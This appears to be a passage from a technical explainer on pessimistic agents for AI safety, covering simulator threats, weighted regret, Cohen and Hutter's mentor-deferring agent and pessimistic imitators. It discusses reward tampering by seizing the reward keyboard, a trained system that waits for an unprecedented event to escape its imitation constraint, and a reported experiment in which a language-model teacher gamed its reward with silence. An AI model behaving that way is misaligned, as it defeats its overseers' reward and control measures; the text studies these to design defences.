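The post's example of a threat to exclude is the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A model of the world that included this threat would be too complex for the adversary to choose, provided the agent isn't too pessimistic. But the proposal also relies on keeping some hostile hypotheses. The aim is to train an agent that never lies, using data in which every lie led to the lowest reward. The most probable model may be that only lies people can recognise lead to punishment. The adversary must therefore be able to choose a model in which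 all lies lead to punishment, including subtle ones that no human has ever encountered.

Designers therefore need a complexity allowance that admits a simulator that punishes lies but excludes one that punishes ferry passengers. Such an allowance may exist, because "all lies" is a short rule for anyone who already has the concept of a lie. Preferring simple models is an old principle with its own justification, but the size of the allowance depends on which threats the designers want the agent to take seriously.

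The post has other answers for an agent that is too pessimistic to act. More training data can limit the adversary to hypotheses in which some courses of action have turned out well, though a mimic fits the same data and predicts punishment the next time. The post also argues that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would fail gracefully, not catastrophically. That is plausible for {N, W}, where the agent waits. With {N, O}, however, the agent does whatever the simulator demands, which could be anything.

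### Excluding simulators by content

A designer could instead exclude hypotheses simply because they involve simulators. Kosoy calls a prior that does this an "atheist prior". She thinks designers might in principle construct one for an AI with the help of metacosmology, her proposed study of possible simulators, but that this might be very difficult in practice.

The hypotheses in a very broad prior are unlabeled programs or formulas, and a program that computes a world run by someone else may look much like one that computes an ordinary world with a strange rule. Even excluding every hypothesis with a simulator in it wouldn't be enough, because if a law of nature ruined everyone who worked on the thousandth morning, Work would have the same minimum as it has with a punishing simulator.

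If designers excluded every hypothesis in which an act goes well many times and then suddenly causes disaster, they would also exclude real dangers. For example, a weak bridge behaves like a sound one until a heavy enough lorry crosses it.

Excluding a hypothesis is also a mistake if the hypothesis is true. By the thresholds found earlier, leaving out O is a good bet if its probability is below 7/9 when the punishment leaves the agent with 0, but only if its probability is below about 0.0007 when the punishment leaves the agent with −1,000. The agent can't correct the mistake through experience, because Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero, even if the simulator openly reveals itself.

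One could defend excluding simulator hypotheses by arguing that nobody runs our world. Bostrom's argument leaves two other possibilities open, but that hardly justifies certainty that we aren't simulated. Kosoy is interested in the atheist prior because of the risk that potential simulators could influence an AI, so the reason for the exclusion is the decisions it produces. Her suggestion that a prior can express which hypotheses an agent most needs to do well under could justify this. On that reading, the designers accept whatever the agent loses if simulators exist, without claiming that they don't.

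*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests a milder restriction by content, in which an agent is pessimistic about some questions and risk-neutral about others. It could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, for example, but use ordinary probabilities for whether God hates ferry passengers. The agent would still consider simulator hypotheses, but an improbable one would have little influence on its decisions unless the stakes were enormous.

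To do this, designers have to list the questions that call for pessimism. Cohen and Hutter turned to general pessimism because they thought nobody could specify all the bad outcomes in a complex environment. A list may be feasible for lying, where designers can supply examples, but it won't cover dangers they haven't thought of.

### Weighting regret instead of cutting

Halpern and Leung object that any set of distributions draws a "sharp boundary" between what is possible and what isn't. They keep every distribution and give each a weight between 0 and 1, with the highest weight set to 1. The agent multiplies an act's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and chooses the act whose largest product is smallest. If all the weights are 1, this rule is minimax regret.

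For {N, O}, let N have weight 1 and O have weight w:

| Act | Regret under N | Weighted regret under O | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 0.2w | 0.2w |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.2w | 0.4 |
| Obey | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent works whatever w is. If O has weight 1, the agent obeys only when N's weight is below 2/7. A Bayesian also switches at this ratio, where O has 3.5 times N's weight. The weights also help with {N, W}, where an agent using plain minimax regret waits, but one using the weights works if W's weight is below 0.8.

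This agent uses only the largest product of weight and punishment, whereas a Bayesian adds the products up. The largest product stays finite for the earlier series of simulators, who threatened punishments of 2, 4, 8 and so on with weights that halved each time. If the punishments grow faster than the weights shrink, the products grow without limit, so the agent may still need a floor on its utilities.

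Taking the largest product can also solve the counting problem, depending on how the agent weights the variants. Suppose O punishes with −100, so that the agent obeys once w exceeds about 0.007. With probabilities of 0.94 for N and 0.035 for O, w is about 0.037, so the agent obeys. If ten variants of O share its probability equally, each has a w of about 0.0037 and the agent works. If each variant gets the full weight of 0.037 instead, the agent still obeys after the split. Halpern and Leung's weights allow this because they don't have to add up to one.

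The weights change with the evidence. In Halpern and Leung's main example, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs. Either one or ten cupcakes have broken, depending on the height of the stairs.

| Act | One broken | Ten broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot checks, because the largest regret for checking is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for either of the other acts. A passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This report is about 90% likely if one cupcake is broken and 35% likely if ten are, so the weight on ten falls to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret for continuing drops to about 3,900, and the robot continues without checking. An agent that only conditioned each distribution in a set would have learned nothing about which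 of the two was right.

Halpern and Leung's reason for changing a weight therefore doesn't depend on what the agent will do. Their method assumes that the process producing the observations stays the same, which rules out a simulator who decides afresh each morning. It also leaves a mimic's weight relative to N unchanged, as Bayes' rule does, so the starting weights still matter. The robot gives both of its hypotheses a weight of 1 because it has no reason to prefer either. An agent that did the same with N and O would be using plain minimax regret again, and would obey if the punishment were severe enough.

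## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter want certain punishing hypotheses to determine what their agent does, whereas most of the remedies so far try to prevent this. They designed the agent to avoid being the first to make something happen, even something its designers never thought of. It holds back because one of its world-models predicts zero reward forever once that thing happens. If such predictions leave the agent without an acceptable act, it defers to a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that the designers already know to be safe.

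### How the agent chooses

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value under a world-model is the average reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, as described earlier, the agent updates its weights, takes the heaviest world-models until they exceed β, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. Call that value Y. The agent then decides whether to follow this policy or defer:

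1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their weights. It then calculates X, the value of the mentor's policy if both models are right.
2. It draws a random positive number Z, for instance between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the next act. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The mentor makes up for the maxmin rule's reluctance to experiment. Suppose the top two models are N, in which the world is ordinary, and W, in which a simulator punishes work from the first day. On its own, the agent would wait every day, for a worst-case value Y of 0.5. If it draws N and a model in which the mentor always works, X is 0.9, which is 0.4 above Y, so the agent defers to the mentor with probability 0.2. The mentor then goes to work, and a single morning of work without punishment refutes W.

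By working, the mentor can also rule out the earlier mimics M_n, in which the nth day of work brings ruin, one at a time. If they have the same weights as before and N has a weight of 0.9, then with β = 0.95 the mentor has to work two mornings before N's weight alone exceeds β and the agent starts working on its own. With β = 0.99995, the mentor has to work twelve. But nothing protects the mentor during those mornings, so if M_3 is true, the mentor's third day of work causes the ruin.

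### Why the agent respects precedent

An event, in Cohen and Hutter's sense, is any set of histories that end with an act, such as all histories in which someone has just opened a certain dam. Their main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns an event E that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent never makes E happen for the first time at any point in its life:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

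Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its prior weight. The proof uses another model, μ_E, which agrees with μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The number c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ.

Since μ_E mimics the true model, its weight stays at c_E times the true model's weight until E happens. The true model can lose weight when the observations happen to fit other models better, but it rarely loses much. One divided by its weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler can't expect to profit, so the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in twenty.

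Suppose c_E is 0.01 and w(μ) is 0.1. The true model then has at least a 95% chance of keeping its weight above 0.005 forever, and while it does, μ_E has a weight above 0.00005. If β is 0.99995, the other models together weigh too little to exceed β, so the top set must include μ_E. Any policy whose next act would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not cause E. This β matches the formula, which requires 1 − β to be 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee.

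The 5% risk doesn't accumulate over many events, because the guarantee fails only if the true model loses too much weight. Otherwise, the agent respects every precedent whose c_E is at least 0.01. Designers therefore don't need to list the catastrophes they fear. How the agent divides its other hypotheses doesn't matter here, although splitting μ_E into variants with less weight would require a higher β.

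However, the agent can't distinguish a catastrophe from a harmless novelty. If a short rule describes the first letter anyone writes in green ink, the agent will leave writing that letter to the mentor too.

Events that take longer to describe need a higher β. With a simplicity prior and a 20-bit rule, c_E is about one millionth, and the same 95% guarantee needs a β of about 0.999999995. Having the mentor make all the choices for a period can lower the required β by giving the true model more weight before the agent takes over. If w(μ) has risen to 0.9 and c_E is still 0.01, a β of 0.99955 is enough.

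The theorem also requires μ_E to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that the computer can check for with the time and memory left over. An event happens as soon as someone acts, so slow disasters need separate treatment. Cohen has pointed out that taking an action that will probably cause E later is also an event, but checking for it may require more computation than the limits allow.

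If a computer can check within the limits which acts the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes any of them approaches 1 as β approaches 1. The agent also has no reason to cause E as a means to something else, because once it has caused E, every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

### When every act ties at zero

Earlier, opposite threats left a maxmin agent indifferent between all its acts. Cohen and Hutter's agent calls its mentor in that situation.

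The following example is not from their paper. Suppose the agent can ring a bell at time T, an otherwise unimportant act. One simulator will end all reward if the agent rings the bell then, and another will end all reward if it doesn't.

| World-model | Weight | Ring at T | Don't ring at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: the ordinary world | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| F: a simulator punishes ringing | 0.06 | 0 | 0.9 |
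| G: a simulator punishes not ringing | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0 |

If β is 0.95, the agent includes only N and F, which together weigh 0.96, and doesn't ring the bell. If β is 0.97, it includes all three models. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0 at time T, so the mentor decides. If the mentor rings the bell and the rewards continue, that refutes F. G remains, but its trigger can no longer occur, so it makes the same predictions as N from then on. The agent can act for itself again after deferring once.

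As with the earlier tie, randomising would help. If the agent could toss a coin at T, its worst-case value would be 0.45 and it wouldn't need the mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies, arguing that one of these is always optimal. That is true for a single world-model, but not for a minimum over several. Theorem 11 depends on this restriction, because a policy that caused E with probability one half would have a positive value under μ_E, and the agent might choose it.

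The rule that calls the mentor when Y is 0 gives less protection if the simulator leaves one act unpunished. Suppose the top set contains N, with weight about 0.9, and O, in which a simulator punishes everything except Obey. Obey has a worst-case value of 0.2, so Y isn't 0. If the mentor would work, the agent defers with probability only about 0.3, and otherwise it copies the digits. Reducing Obey's value to 0.001 would raise the probability of deferral only to about 0.4.

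A higher β solves this problem if nobody has copied the digits before. The top set then also contains a model in which the first copying ends all reward, so Obey's worst-case value drops to 0 and the mentor chooses. A threat can therefore make the agent do something unprecedented only if β is high enough for the top set to include the threat but too low for it to include the opposite threat. If the mentor has already copied the digits, the protection is weaker, because the only remaining models that punish copying are more specific, such as one that punishes copying on this particular day.

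### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's own policy is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero. Both results hold even if the agent is very pessimistic.

As data accumulate, each of the agent's top models either comes to match the true model's predictions of the observations that follow from the agent's behaviour or loses all its weight in the limit. The proof uses this to show that the worst-case value of the agent's policy approaches its true value. If the mentor still seemed able to do much better, the agent would keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row. It would then learn what the mentor's policy achieves, and its own policy would have to be at least as good. The agent doesn't need to refute μ_E for this, because μ and μ_E make the same predictions as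 long as nobody causes E.

The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. In the long run, the agent chooses heads clearly more than half the time, whatever β is, so an observer could eventually tell it apart from the mentor. Raising β therefore doesn't turn the agent into an imitation of its mentor.

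Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could outdo a human mentor in a complex world. They think people very often overlook patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real, and that an agent with a β of 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. But β may have to be much closer to 1 for safety, and Cohen has said he isn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

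### What the guarantees assume

The results about reward compare the agent with what the mentor would achieve from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that such guarantees ignore earlier mistakes. An agent that has entered a trap, where it can get only low reward, counts as successful from then on because every act is equally good. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, only Theorem 11 protects against such losses, and it covers only unprecedented events that the agent itself would cause.

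Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result for an agent with a mentor. Over time, the agent's average shortfall from what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. But they assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Their bound on the total shortfall also grows quickly with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, the bound over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{21/22}$, so taking 100 times as many steps lowers the bound on the average shortfall by only about a fifth.

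In 2019, Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent with a mentor, assuming finite numbers of situations and hypotheses. In her result, the agent can learn to do better than a mentor who is safe but not very good, provided the mentor sometimes takes the best action.

All these agents need a competent mentor to ask. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that such a mentor may be too expensive or impractical at scale, and studies agents that can decline to act instead. This approach suits problems where doing nothing is safe, but it wouldn't help against O, whose simulator also punishes waiting.

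Cohen and Hutter also assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true one, that its list of mentor-models includes the mentor's true policy, and that the actual rewards stay above some fixed positive number. The assumption about rewards ensures that Y is 0 only finitely often, because the worst-case value of the agent's behaviour eventually comes close to a true value above zero. According to Cohen, if the designers broke this assumption, only the results about reward would fail, and the safety results would still hold.

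Nobody could run the agent as Cohen and Hutter define it, unless its list of models were very simple. Their algorithm evaluates every possible future up to some horizon. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before and the designers accept an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two acts, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are more than 10²⁷⁶ futures. The algorithm also takes a new minimum over the models at each step of a plan, so the worst model can change along the way. This may make the algorithm more pessimistic than the definition.

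### Tampering with the reward

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that pessimism discourages wireheading, or interfering with the process that provides the reward. Suppose someone types in the agent's rewards at a keyboard. The reward is whatever anyone types according to one world-model, and depends on how satisfied the operators are according to another. Both models fit the data equally well until somebody interferes with the keyboard.

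Suppose behaving well is worth 0.8 under both models, and seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. A Bayesian with only these two models seizes the keyboard once the keyboard model's weight exceeds 0.8. Even at lower weights, it might gain from a small experiment to learn which model is right. With both models in its top set, the pessimistic agent gives seizing the keyboard a value of 0 and behaves well. The satisfaction model plays the same role as W in the set {N, W}, but here the designers want the agent to hold back.

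The argument works only if the satisfaction model has enough weight to be among the models the agent considers. Cohen thinks this requires a much lower β than a strong guarantee against human extinction would. But what someone types may be much easier to describe than what satisfies people. If the satisfaction model takes 20 more bits to describe than the typing model, it has about a millionth of the weight, and a β of 0.95 leaves it out. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and say that one should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

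### Pessimism and infra-Bayesianism

When Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism, Cohen commented that their thinking seemed similar to his. After reading part of his paper, Kosoy replied that the two theories were very different. She said that Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and use pessimism to avoid traps, whereas she and Appel use pessimism to avoid assuming realizability and, to a first approximation, ignore traps. Cohen agreed about the results but said that the two theories' procedures for choosing acts were alike. Kosoy granted that both use maximin and thought there might be some way to merge the theories.

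A merger would have to deal with the theories' different uses of weights. Cohen and Hutter use weights only to decide which models to include, and the included models then count in full. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, a hypothesis with a small weight has little influence. Suppose an agent uses the weighted rule with the earlier figures, 0.1 for μ and 0.001 for μ_E. If its other hypotheses favor neither choice, it will cause E whenever doing so promises more than a 1% gain in the ordinary world. The weights that stop an improbable simulator from controlling the agent therefore also remove most of the caution that Theorem 11 provides.

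The theorem requires realizability, meaning that the true world-model μ is in the agent's list. Otherwise w(μ) is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. A partial description that contains the true world might take μ's place, but the proof would need a new argument that such a description keeps its weight.

### Imitators

Cohen has since applied the same idea to agents that imitate a person instead of pursuing reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of the most probable models of a demonstrator and takes each act with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one model gives two acts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first act with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator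 to choose.

This imitator has finite bounds that the reward-seeking agent lacks. With high probability, an event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator made every choice is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The sum over all time of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is also finite. In a toy problem about recommending restaurants, the imitator started with about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 490 times on average, and in 20 runs no client left because of bad recommendations.

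In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a model like μ_E to criticise a common safety measure, in which developers train an AI system to earn reward but penalise it for straying from a "base policy" that imitates people. If the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian, then for every model of how people behave, it also has a model in which they behave that way until some unprecedented event E and pursue maximum reward from then on. Data from before E fits both models equally well. The system can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward itself, at a penalty no larger than roughly the length of a program that detects E and then pursues reward. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

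They tested part of this argument with a language model, Mixtral, playing a teacher. The teacher earned more reward for more positive replies from the student, and a fixed limit restricted how far it could depart from Mixtral's normal behaviour. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under the looser of two limits, another language model preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows a trained system exploiting a simple behaviour to which its imitator still assigned some probability, though it involved no unprecedented event of the kind in the theorem.

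Their remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. As long as its set of models contains the true model of the trusted people, it never gives an act a higher probability than they would. An act they would never take then has probability zero, so a policy with a finite penalty cannot take it. The system may have no permitted act left and have to ask for help, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does when Y is 0.

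Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, brings together the reward-seeking agent and the imitator, and adds a faster statistical method for measuring uncertainty, which both need. The 2024 paper still calls it an open question how to approximate the pessimistic imitator on real computers. One option is to train several models and take the minimum over them. Cohen and his co-authors hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. A few models trained on the same data might all predict that things will continue as usual after E, and then the minimum would give the agent no reason to avoid E.
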